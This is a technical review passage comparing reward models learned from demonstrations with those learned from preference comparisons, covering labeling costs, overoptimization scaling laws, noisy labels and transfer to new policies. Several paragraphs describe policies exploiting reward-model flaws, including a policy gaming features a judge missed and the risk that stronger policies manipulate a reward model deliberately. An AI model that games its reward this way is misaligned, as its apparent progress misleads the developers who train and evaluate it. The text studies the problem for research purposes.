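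According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues, the reward model in the last row learned from UltraFeedback and UltraChat combined, with the starting model's outputs as the rejected responses in the UltraChat pairs. The row therefore shows what pooling the two datasets with fixed negatives can achieve, and does not test the alternating algorithm.

These results are from 2024, on models that are now small and old. The tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, from October 2026, still uses the same RewardBench figures. Since 2024, members of the team have worked on learning from demonstrations alone, and other groups have developed different ways of combining demonstrations with preference comparisons.

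### When demonstrators and annotators disagree

AIHF's averaging makes sense if both kinds of data reflect the same reward on the same scale. In the example with $w_1=1$, the bonus for good advice is 1.95, which matches neither the 1.39 implied by the demonstrations alone nor the 2.94 implied by the comparisons alone. The demonstrators and annotators both favour good advice, but the annotators do so more consistently, perhaps because good advice is easier to recognize than to write.

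Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, handle such differences by multiplying the reward in each source's likelihood by a rationality coefficient for that source. If the coefficient is 1 for annotators and 0.47 for demonstrators, a bonus of 2.94 fits both. Unlike a weight such as $w_1$, which changes how much a source counts, the coefficient changes how large a reward the source's choices imply.

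AIHF already contains one such coefficient, because the demonstrator's choices depend on $r/\beta$ and the annotators' on $r$. If $\beta=0.1$ and both groups favour good advice 80% of the time, the demonstrations imply a reward bonus of 0.14 for good advice, while the comparisons imply 1.39. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the policy move further also changes how the two sources combine.

Brown and colleagues' algorithm, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the learner does and failed demonstrations below it, and fits the reward model to these rankings and the preference comparisons together. When feedback was limited, it clearly outperformed the usual method of fitting the reward model to demonstrations first and then fine-tuning it on comparisons. They note that during fine-tuning, the reward model may forget what it learned only from the demonstrations. They tested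 LEOPARD in simulated environments with artificial feedback, not on language models.

No positive coefficient can resolve a real conflict between the demonstrations and the preference labels. Suppose the demonstrators refuse all questions about medicine doses, while the annotators prefer careful answers. Training on the joint objective will produce a compromise that may satisfy neither group. The developer has to decide whose judgement counts for such questions. Before joint training, the developer could help find these conflicts by fitting a separate reward model to each source and looking for pairs of responses that the two models rank in opposite order.

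There is little evidence on how to choose $w_1$. Li and colleagues describe it as reflecting the relative amounts of the two kinds of data, but they varied it only for Direct AIHF:

| Weight on the SFT term | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.5% |
| 0.001 | 63.8% |
| 0.0001 | 64.3% |

The smallest weight worked best, although plain DPO, which has no SFT term, reached only 63.2%. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, a new comparison initially pushes up the log-probability of its winner with a strength of 0.05, 500 times the SFT weight of 0.0001. Such a weak SFT term seems unlikely to add a full point, so some of the gain may be chance.

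### Anchoring reinforcement learning to expert responses

Demonstrations can also hold a policy in place while another reward improves it. In *AAPA*, Qian, An and colleagues (2025) add a small term to the training loss that favours responses resembling a stored expert response to the same prompt. Their discriminator is an adapted version of POLAR, which they keep frozen. They convert its score $r$ into

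$$1-8\big(\sigma(r)-0.5\big)^2,$$

which is 1 at $r=0$ and approaches −1 in both directions.

The formula makes the anchor sensitive to format. For the question about the letter r in "strawberry", it converts POLAR-7B's scores to 0.77 for an exact copy of the reference and 0.35 for a reworded version. The correct answer that first spells out the word gets −0.99, almost the same as the −1.00 for the short sentence with the wrong number.

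In the main experiments, the other reward was a verifier that checked whether responses followed their instructions. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters generated the expert responses. After SFT and GRPO, a policy with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 77.4% on two tests of instruction following, and adding the anchor to both stages raised this to 79.9%. For a policy with four billion parameters, the average rose from 89.8% to 90.7%. Qian and colleagues emphasize the full method's larger gains over GRPO alone, 5.8 and 3.8 points, which include the benefit of SFT.

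Much of the benefit may come from response length. Qian and colleagues replaced the discriminator with two anchors based only on length. On one test, the larger policy scored 88.2% and 89.7% with these anchors, compared with 88.5% with POLAR.

The anchor worked only as a separate term with a low weight. In one set of runs, training with the verifier alone gave 76.3%. Adding the anchor's value to the verifier's reward gave 73.1%, and using the anchor as a separate term gave 78.9%. When the two are added together, a close copy of the expert response can earn almost a full point even if it fails the check, while a correct response in another format may earn about zero. Qian and colleagues recommend a weight between 0.0001 and 0.01 for the separate term.

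In another experiment, a 20-billion-parameter reward model replaced the verifier. The 0.6-billion-parameter policy scored 56.6% on instruction following before training. Two thirds of the way through the data, its score had fallen to 16.7% without an anchor and 19.6% with a frozen, low-weight one, although the learned reward had kept rising.

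## Costs in human labels and computation

Writing a demonstration usually takes longer than comparing responses. Whether demonstrations are worth the extra time depends on how much longer they take and how much each kind of label improves the reward model.

### Times and prices

The most direct measurement of labeling time is from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI project whose labelers both wrote and compared summaries. They needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 more to write a summary of it, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a comparison 4. When labelers compared three summaries of the same passage, they read it only once, and the time per comparison fell to 1.8 minutes. InstructGPT's contractors ranked more responses per prompt, at least four, which produced at least 198,000 comparisons in all.

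Longer responses take longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent 7 minutes choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people, some of them unpaid authors, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, so time can be as much of a constraint as budget.

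Experts can also compare outputs quickly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare drafts of legal work, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. They valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how the lawyers were recruited, so a comparison cost $4 or $32. If the same lawyer needed an hour to write a good draft, one demonstration would cost about as much as 31 comparisons. However, the comparisons were noisy, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66% of the time.

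Published prices for general annotators are less reliable than they look. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) prices a human demonstration at $0.50 to $1.00 and a comparison at $0.67, which would make their costs similar. But the first figure comes from a 2021 paper on building benchmarks, and at $20 an hour a dollar pays for only three minutes of writing. The second comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which scaled Google's list price for classifying 50 words to the length of a typical example. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 per comparison, a figure derived from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers also had to converse with the model.

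### What $10,000 buys

At $20 an hour, $10,000 pays for 500 hours of labeling at the speeds of the book-summary project, excluding the cost of prompts, training and quality control.

| Task | Minutes each | Number bought | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing demonstrations | 6.5 | 4,615 | 4,615 to 9,231 |
| Comparing one pair per passage | 4 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Comparing three summaries per passage | 1.8 | 16,667 | about 14,400 |

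The last column compares labels by their Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown number. Here that number is the reward bonus for good advice in the letter to the professor. The policy gives good advice half the time, and we assume that demonstrators write it 80% of the time and that annotators choose it over bad advice 80% of the time. A choice between good and bad advice then carries Fisher information of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. Two letters from the policy differ in their advice only half the time, so the average comparison carries 0.08.

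A demonstration contrasted with a single policy letter also carries 0.08, because the two again differ half the time. But a developer can sample many letters from the policy and learn almost exactly how often it gives good advice. The demonstration then carries the full 0.16 and is worth two comparisons. (Comparisons made in sets of three are worth slightly less than separate ones because they overlap. Three summaries have only six possible orders, or 2.58 bits of information instead of 3.)

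Comparisons therefore become the better value once a demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a comparison, depending on the number of negatives. In the book-summary project, the ratio was 1.6 for single comparisons and 3.6 for comparisons in threes. With plenty of negatives, demonstrations are better value than single comparisons but worse than comparisons in threes. At the lawyers' assumed ratio of 31, comparisons are much better value.

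This calculation favors demonstrations in one respect, because it leaves out the sign-off and all the other source cues that the reward model learns along with the advice. It also leaves out a benefit of demonstrations, which is that they can be used for SFT as well. The book-summary team notes that a demonstration may contain thousands of bits of information and a comparison less than one, but most of those bits specify wording and have little to do with quality.

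Raghavendra and colleagues tested a related choice in over 1,000 training runs, splitting budgets of up to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference training, mostly with DPO. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, spending more on comparisons improved results. On three of four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. They also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 between the two types of data. At most of these ratios, comparisons were the better purchase after some initial SFT. Since they used demonstrations only for SFT, their results may understate what demonstrations are worth to someone who also fits a reward model to them.

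### Demonstrations that already exist

Using existing text as demonstrations avoids the work of writing them. Besides hospital records, Sun and van der Schaar mention conversations between customers and expert support staff. For their grant experiment, Bou and colleagues downloaded 45,764 records from a public NIH database, and basic cleaning removed only 46 of them. Collecting biomedical abstracts took more work because the team had to search Google Scholar, extract the titles and abstracts with a language model, and match the papers against a second database to check their field.

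An archive also contains mistakes, so someone has to decide which records to use as demonstrations. Choosing the best support agents and using all their conversations takes far fewer decisions than comparing responses one pair at a time. In some archives, other people have already made the selection. All the NIH abstracts in the experiment came from funded grants, and VARL's human stories were ones that Reddit users had rated highly. Reviewers and readers had in effect supplied preference labels, although for another purpose.

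Votes can be a poor guide to quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on a data set of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. These models did worse than untrained ones, perhaps because Reddit users also reward jokes and because early or prominent comments collect more votes. A developer who picks demonstrations by votes risks introducing the same biases.

### Preference labels inside model-written demonstrations

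A stronger model can write demonstrations for a tiny fraction of the human price. In February 2025, GPT-4o cost Raghavendra and colleagues $0.0023 per demonstration in school mathematics and $0.0011 per comparison. Longer texts from better models cost more. For *Writing-RL* (2025), four models wrote reference responses to long-form writing tasks for a total of $609, $376 of it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using models is still the only practical way to get very large sets of demonstrations, because a million human demonstrations at 6.5 minutes each would take about 108,000 hours.

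Part of the reason these demonstrations are so good for the price is that someone else has already paid for preference labels. Several experiments described as needing no preference labels relied on them indirectly:

| Experiment | Author of the demonstrations | How preference labels entered |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human comparisons |
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues, summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Its developers trained it on human comparisons |
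| Zeng, Liu and colleagues, dialogues, and SPIN | OpenAI's chat models | OpenAI trained them on human comparisons |
| Li and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Language models | Annotators had preferred each response to another |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Probably through the training of both models, and of the model that grades responses |

*Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. A developer who uses a model already trained on such data as a demonstrator avoids paying for it again. But experiments with these demonstrators can't show that demonstrations would work as well if no one had collected preference labels. VARL's bug fixes are better evidence on this point because programmers wrote them, although VARL used a verifier to judge correctness.

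### Comparisons made by a model

Anyone willing to use a model to write demonstrations could also use one to label preferences. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that a comparison by GPT-4 cost $0.06, about a tenth of the price of a human comparison. Two years later, a comparison by GPT-4o cost $0.0011.

Banerjee and colleagues break down the cost for about 106,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate responses. An eight-billion-parameter model generated them all for $15.56. Comparing the candidates with a 32-billion-parameter judge cost $1,053, because it voted 32 times on every pair. A single vote per pair would have cost about $33. Demonstrations for the same number of prompts would cost about $244 at GPT-4o's price for school mathematics, so whether they cost more or less than AI comparisons depends on how many votes the developer wants.

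The choice of judge affects the cost even more. According to *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), labelling one text costs at most about $0.0025 with a self-hosted model but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to what crowdworkers charge. These prices are for sentiment labels, but at $0.36 per vote, one vote on each of the 106,000 pairs would cost about $38,000.

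Banerjee and colleagues found that AI-labelled comparisons did at least as well as human-labelled ones at every budget where they tested both. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars. Human-labelled comparisons became competitive only at $13,000, on helpfulness, where they overtook the AI-labelled ones for two of three models. A language model judged these results, and the two kinds of data contained different responses as well as different labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a human judgement.

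Demonstrations are therefore not clearly cheaper than AI comparisons. They also offer little privacy advantage, since a hospital can run an open judge model on its own machines. Their advantage is that they can convey preferences the judge does not already have, such as how a particular hospital wants its discharge letters written.

### Computing costs

Getting negative examples takes almost no extra computation in reinforcement learning, because the policy has to write responses anyway and the reward model can train on the same ones. In Bou and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs, the policy wrote 512 responses per step, or about two million over 4,000 steps. That is about 137 for each of the 15,000 demonstrations. Writing responses is slow. It took about 75% of the time in each step in the agent-training system described in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*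 (2026). But a policy trained on a preference reward model would have to write just as many responses.

The extra computation comes from scoring the responses and retraining the judge that scores them. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. If a policy with 1.7 billion parameters writes 3,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, and a judge with 32 billion parameters reads a 300-token extract, the judge does about twice as much work as the policy. If the judge read all 3,000 tokens, it would do about 19 times as much work as the policy. Leaving the reasoning out of the extract saves this computation and also removes a clue to the response's source.

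A judge's total parameter count can also overstate how much computation it needs per token. Bou and colleagues' judge has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion per token, fewer than the 32 billion in the policy it scored. All 235 billion still have to fit in memory, and training the judge takes more memory for its gradients. Bou and colleagues call judge capacity a practical bottleneck.

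Refitting PARED's 44 weights takes next to no computation, but a grader with 27 billion parameters first has to read every response from a policy with three billion, using about nine times as much computation per token as the policy. Most of POLAR's computation happens in advance. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training seven billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens takes $1.5\times10^{23}$ operations, or roughly 100,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its top speed. That is far too much for a single task and makes sense only if many projects share the resulting model.

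Cheap negatives become outdated as the policy changes, as PARED's frozen reward showed. Human comparisons do too, and they are much more expensive to replace. If a developer wants 10,000 fresh pairs after each of ten rounds of training, human comparisons at 1.8 minutes each would cost $60,000 in wages. Having a model judge all 100,000 pairs, with 32 votes per pair, would cost about $1,000. With existing demonstrations, the developer needs only 100,000 new responses from the policy, which would cost about $15 at Banerjee and colleagues' prices for an eight-billion-parameter model. This is worthwhile only while the demonstrations are better than the policy's responses. After that, the developer has to pay for better demonstrations or for comparisons.

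## Robustness, overoptimization and use in reinforcement learning compared

A reward model that is cheap to build is still a poor choice if it trains the policy toward the wrong behavior. The eight cases differ in their reward models' training data and in how the researchers tested the models, and few include a preference reward model for comparison.

| Case | Positive samples | Negative samples | Frozen or refitted | How the reward was tested | Preference reward model compared? |
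|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | SFT model's responses | Initial model's responses | Frozen | Best-of-N selection | Yes, but its labels concern other models' responses |
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues | Demonstrations | Current policy's responses | Refitted each round | Human choices between summaries, RewardBench, policy training | No |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | Previous policy's responses | Refitted each round (implicit reward) | Policy benchmarks | No, only DPO on preference pairs |
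| PARED | Demonstrations | Policy's responses | Both | Best-of-16 selection, policy training | No |
| VARL | Demonstrations | Policy's responses that pass the verifier | Refitted | Policy training | No |
| RAL | Demonstrations | Policy's responses | Refitted | Policy training, with verifiers used only for evaluation | No |
| POLAR | Text by the same model as the reference response, then second-ranked responses | Text by another model, then third-ranked responses | Frozen | Ranked responses, policy training | Yes, but POLAR also learns from preference labels |
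| AIHF | Demonstrations and preferred responses | Policy's responses and rejected responses | Refitted | RewardBench, policy training | Yes, but AIHF learns from the same comparisons plus demonstrations |

None of the eight cases in the table is an equal test of reward models learned from demonstrations and those learned from preference labels. An equal test would fit both to the same prompts at the same cost, then train the same policy on each. PARED, VARL and RAL, all from 2026, use SFT, DPO, verifiers or frozen graders as baselines.

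Three results compare rewards learned from demonstrations with rewards learned from preference labels, but in each the two rewards also learned from different prompts or responses. Demonstrations did better on harmlessness in Sun and van der Schaar's selection tests and in Cheng and colleagues' training on refusals. Preference labels did slightly better on helpfulness in the same selection tests and on RewardBench, where Zeng, Viano and colleagues report the preference reward model's score. These results suggest that the two kinds of reward perform about equally well, with some variation by task, but there is very little evidence.

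### The laws of overoptimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

They measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before optimization. The improvement $R$ in the large model's score followed two formulas:

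$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The first describes best-of-N selection and the second describes reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-N selection, the improvement peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, for example, it peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and reaches zero at 16. Under reinforcement learning, the improvement peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines more slowly.

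Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial, not from a theory. They settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

The two constants reflect different errors. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow bell curves, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Such noise reduces the gain but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline, and so most of $b$, to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. A policy five times as large gained less but peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty did no better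 than stopping early, although this may depend on the settings.

The 2022 policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down for policies that can. Later work has extended the measurements but hasn't tested that warning. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their law, described earlier, the best attainable gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons, which rises only from 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N selection and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, and didn't train a policy.

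Their explanation treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean. Separately, a policy at divergence $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The proof of this limit doesn't depend on the kind of data, so it also covers demonstrations.

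If an expert's letter is as good as the best of 1,000 drafts by the model, it is about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average draft. One demonstration provides a letter this good, whereas finding the best draft would take at least 999 comparisons. But further comparisons can keep finding better letters, while the demonstration in this example contains no information about which letters are better than the expert's. Demonstrations should therefore have the advantage early and comparisons later.

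Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. SPIN, which resembles DPO, probably has the same problem. When Zeng, Liu and colleagues ran SPIN, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.2 after the first round to 3.3 after the second. SPIN's developers had seen no such collapse, so it may be due more to the settings than to the method.

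None of the eight cases fits these laws to a demonstration reward, but Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness scores allow a rough calculation. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain divided by $d$ equals $a-bd$. From N = 2 to N = 50, this ratio stays at 0.16 for their preference reward model and rises from 0.25 to 0.32 for Init–SFT, the reward they recommend. It doesn't fall in either case, so neither reward had begun to break down. For Init–Demo, which compares demonstrations directly with the initial model's responses, the ratio is already −0.23 at N = 2. In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimizing against a reward model improves responses before it makes them worse. Selecting with Init–Demo made them worse from the start, so stopping early can't fix the problem.

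### Errors that more data removes and errors it doesn't

A preference reward model makes most of its errors where it has too little training data. If the longer answer was preferred in every training pair, the model may score an absurdly long answer highly because no pair contained one. Training on comparisons that include such answers corrects the mistake.

A frozen demonstration reward can make the same mistake. It also rewards every habit that set the demonstrator apart from the model when training began, such as ending letters with "Kind regards". Using more letters or a better network would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the sign-off's value more precise.

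PARED's frozen reward, which drove responses to almost three times the demonstrations' length, probably combined both faults.

As an early warning of overoptimization, Wiliński and colleagues suggest checking how often the frozen reward model scores a held-out demonstration above one of the policy's responses. If this happens less than half the time, the reward model usually scores the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. A policy that had become better than its demonstrator would give the same result, so someone still has to read the responses.

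Refitting removes old cues from the reward, and it helps preference reward models too. Gao and colleagues calculated how much it should help if annotators label fresh responses in each of $k$ rounds, $a$ and $b$ stay constant, and the distances add up. Each round then covers a distance of $d/k$, and the total is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

The formula implies that ten rounds would raise the highest attainable gain tenfold, so it must fail beyond some number of rounds, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It should fail sooner for demonstrations, because a new round of negatives leaves the demonstrations unchanged. As the policy approaches them, the useful signal shrinks, and so does $a$. A new round of preference labels, by contrast, can still show which of two excellent letters is better.

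Refitting also changes the reward during training. In Bou and colleagues' experiments with abstracts, the policy's reward followed a sawtooth, rising while the policy exploited a feature the judge had missed and dropping when the judge learned to recognize it. A reward of 0.6 early in training and 0.6 later come from different judges, so the reward curve is a poor measure of progress, and developers need a separate evaluation to decide when to stop. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability when they refitted PARED's 44 weights, possibly because a reward model this small is easier to keep stable.

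### Noisy labels and careless demonstrators

Random errors in preference labels weaken the reward without reversing it. If annotators prefer good advice to bad 80% of the time, the ideal reward bonus for good advice is 1.39. If a third of the labels are then flipped at random, good advice wins only 60% of the comparisons and the bonus falls to 0.41. This smaller bonus still ranks good advice above bad, and more labels make the estimate of it more precise. In one of Aouad and colleagues' tests, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, and the gain still followed the same curve, though the fit was slightly looser.

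Careless demonstrators also seem harmless at first. If two thirds of the demonstrators give good advice 80% of the time and the rest only 20%, then 60% of all demonstrations contain good advice. The bonus for good advice is again 0.41 against a policy that gives it half the time. But if the reward is refitted when the policy reaches 60%, the bonus is zero, and at 65% it is −0.21. More demonstrations from the same people would only make the reward model more confident that bad advice is better. Preference labels tolerate random errors as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but demonstrators have to give good advice more often as the policy improves.

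This comparison makes preference labels look better than they are in one respect, because annotators' errors aren't always random. If annotators consistently prefer answers that are confident but wrong, more labels will also reinforce that mistake. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments exclude this problem, since their artificial annotator defines what is good.

### Learning from demonstrators who are all imperfect

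Filtering out careless demonstrators helps only if some of the remaining ones are good at everything. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They keep every reward consistent with what the developer knows about the demonstrators, rather than looking for the one that best explains the demonstrations.

For each demonstrator $k$, the developer declares an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward $r$ is feasible if

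$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{k}[r]\;\le\;\epsilon_k\qquad\text{for every } k,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ and $\mathbb{E}_k[r]$ that of demonstrator $k$. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but never grow. Many feasible rewards are useless, among them one that scores all behaviour equally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline known to be worse, such as the untrained model.

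The letter to the professor shows how this can work. Anna always gives good advice in a rude tone, Ben is always polite but gives bad advice, and the baseline is rude and gives bad advice. The reward adds a weight $w_g$ for good advice and a weight $w_p$ for politeness. If both weights are positive, the best letter earns $w_g+w_p$. Anna's letters earn $w_p$ less than that, and Ben's earn $w_g$ less. If each shortfall is limited to 0.5, the chosen reward has $w_g=w_p=0.5$, and the highest score goes to a polite letter with good advice, which neither of them ever wrote. An ideal classifier that scores whole letters would instead give any such letter the lowest possible score, because no demonstration is both polite and gives good advice.

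This result requires the reward to be a sum over separate parts, since otherwise one could learn nothing about the combination from Anna's and Ben's letters. It also requires the declared limits to be about right, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. For example, if the developer considers Ben nearly perfect and gives him a limit of 0.1, then $w_g$ can't exceed 0.1, and politeness counts five times as much as good advice.

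Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the feasible rewards approach those that make the ideal behaviour optimal. This holds if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to ideal behaviour, or if no demonstrator is good overall but together they cover enough. They tested the second case on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each known to only one demonstrator. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the ideal route under the learned reward fell from 0.39 to 0.04, while with a maximum-likelihood method it stayed at about 0.55.

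One language-model experiment compared the maximum-likelihood and feasible-set methods on arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and exponentiation. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the other four. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to score the steps, and the researchers measured how often it ranked the correct sequence above a nearly correct one. The maximum-likelihood method ranked the correct sequence higher 32% of the time, below the 50% for a constant reward, because it had learned to favour the demonstrators' frequent mistakes. The feasible-set method reached 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

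The result shows that imperfect demonstrators can mislead a likelihood-based reward and that declared limits can prevent this. The reward is still far from practical. A quarter of the final rankings were wrong, no policy was trained on the reward, and the demonstrators' mistakes were much more uniform than those of real people. Developers also rarely know the limits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues recommend starting with generous limits and tightening them while watching performance on validation data, which requires a separate measure of quality.

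### New prompts and new policies

Most of the tests in the table use new prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. RewardBench is a harder test. On it, the reward that Zeng, Liu and colleagues learned from ordinary chat ranked responses well for reasoning but no better than chance for safety. Preference reward models have gaps too, but developers can fill them by having annotators compare existing responses on the missing topic. Filling a gap in a demonstration reward requires someone to write good responses on that topic.

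New policies raise a problem peculiar to demonstrations. An ideal preference reward doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses. The ideal demonstration reward for a new policy differs from the one for the old policy:

$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x)}.$$

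A developer who reuses the old reward leaves out the last term, which describes how the two policies differ. If the old policy already gave good advice as often as the demonstrator, the old reward has no bonus for good advice, so a weaker new policy would learn nothing about advice from it.

Almost no one has measured how much this matters. Wiliński and colleagues report that PARED transfers to a second model family and a second data set, but they fitted new discriminators each time, so they transferred the training method rather than a learned reward. Dou and colleagues used one frozen POLAR reward for four policies, but all four came from model families that had contributed to the reward's training text.

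### Ranking, training and reuse

A reward model can be used to select among one model's responses, to train a policy, or later to score responses in general. Success at one of these uses is only partial evidence of success at the others.

A reward used to choose among one model's responses has to rank texts that are alike in most ways. The selection tests of Sun and van der Schaar's reward and of PARED are directly relevant. Accuracy in recognizing demonstrations is a poor guide to how well a reward ranks such texts, so a developer could instead have people rank a few hundred sets of the model's responses and compare their rankings with the reward's.

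Results from best-of-n selection carry over to reinforcement learning to some extent. When Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal learned reward instead of equal KL divergence, true quality rose and fell similarly, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Their reward models were frozen and learned from preference labels, so the similarity may not hold for a reward learned from demonstrations whose most misleading cues appear only after the policy has changed.

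Policy training demands less of a reward model in one way, because the reward only has to favor improvements on the policy's current responses. A refitted reward can do this and later stop being useful. The evidence for learning rewards from demonstrations is strongest for this use. In the experiment with grant abstracts, RAL fooled the five language models 35% of the time, compared with only 4% for SFT on the real abstracts. Success depends on the judge and the task. Damani and colleagues found that training with their discriminator alone did not teach the policy to fix bugs correctly. None of these experiments shows whether a preference reward model would have worked better.

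Reward models learned from demonstrations have their weakest record as general scorers, which must work on responses from unfamiliar models long after training. None of the eight cases involves fitting a reward to demonstrations alone for one policy and then reusing it unchanged to train another. POLAR is the most convincing reusable scorer among them, but it depends on human rankings.

### Going beyond the demonstrator

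In the earlier examples, once the policy outdid the demonstrator, a refitted reward moved the policy back toward the demonstrator, while a frozen reward could move it further past. Using a frozen reward assumes that whatever distinguished the demonstrator remains good in larger amounts, which is plausible for good advice but false for length.

Few studies have measured whether reward models learned from demonstrations can produce responses better than the demonstrations themselves. Sun and van der Schaar's selected responses outscored the demonstrations on harmlessness, but the summarization policy of Zeng, Liu and colleagues performed worse than the model it imitated. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues make the best theoretical case for surpassing demonstrators, which is that a policy could combine the skills of several, though they have not yet trained a language model that does so.

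Preference labels make it easier to improve on the demonstrations, because an annotator can recognize a better letter than anyone on the team could write. A verifier has the same advantage for tasks that a program can check.
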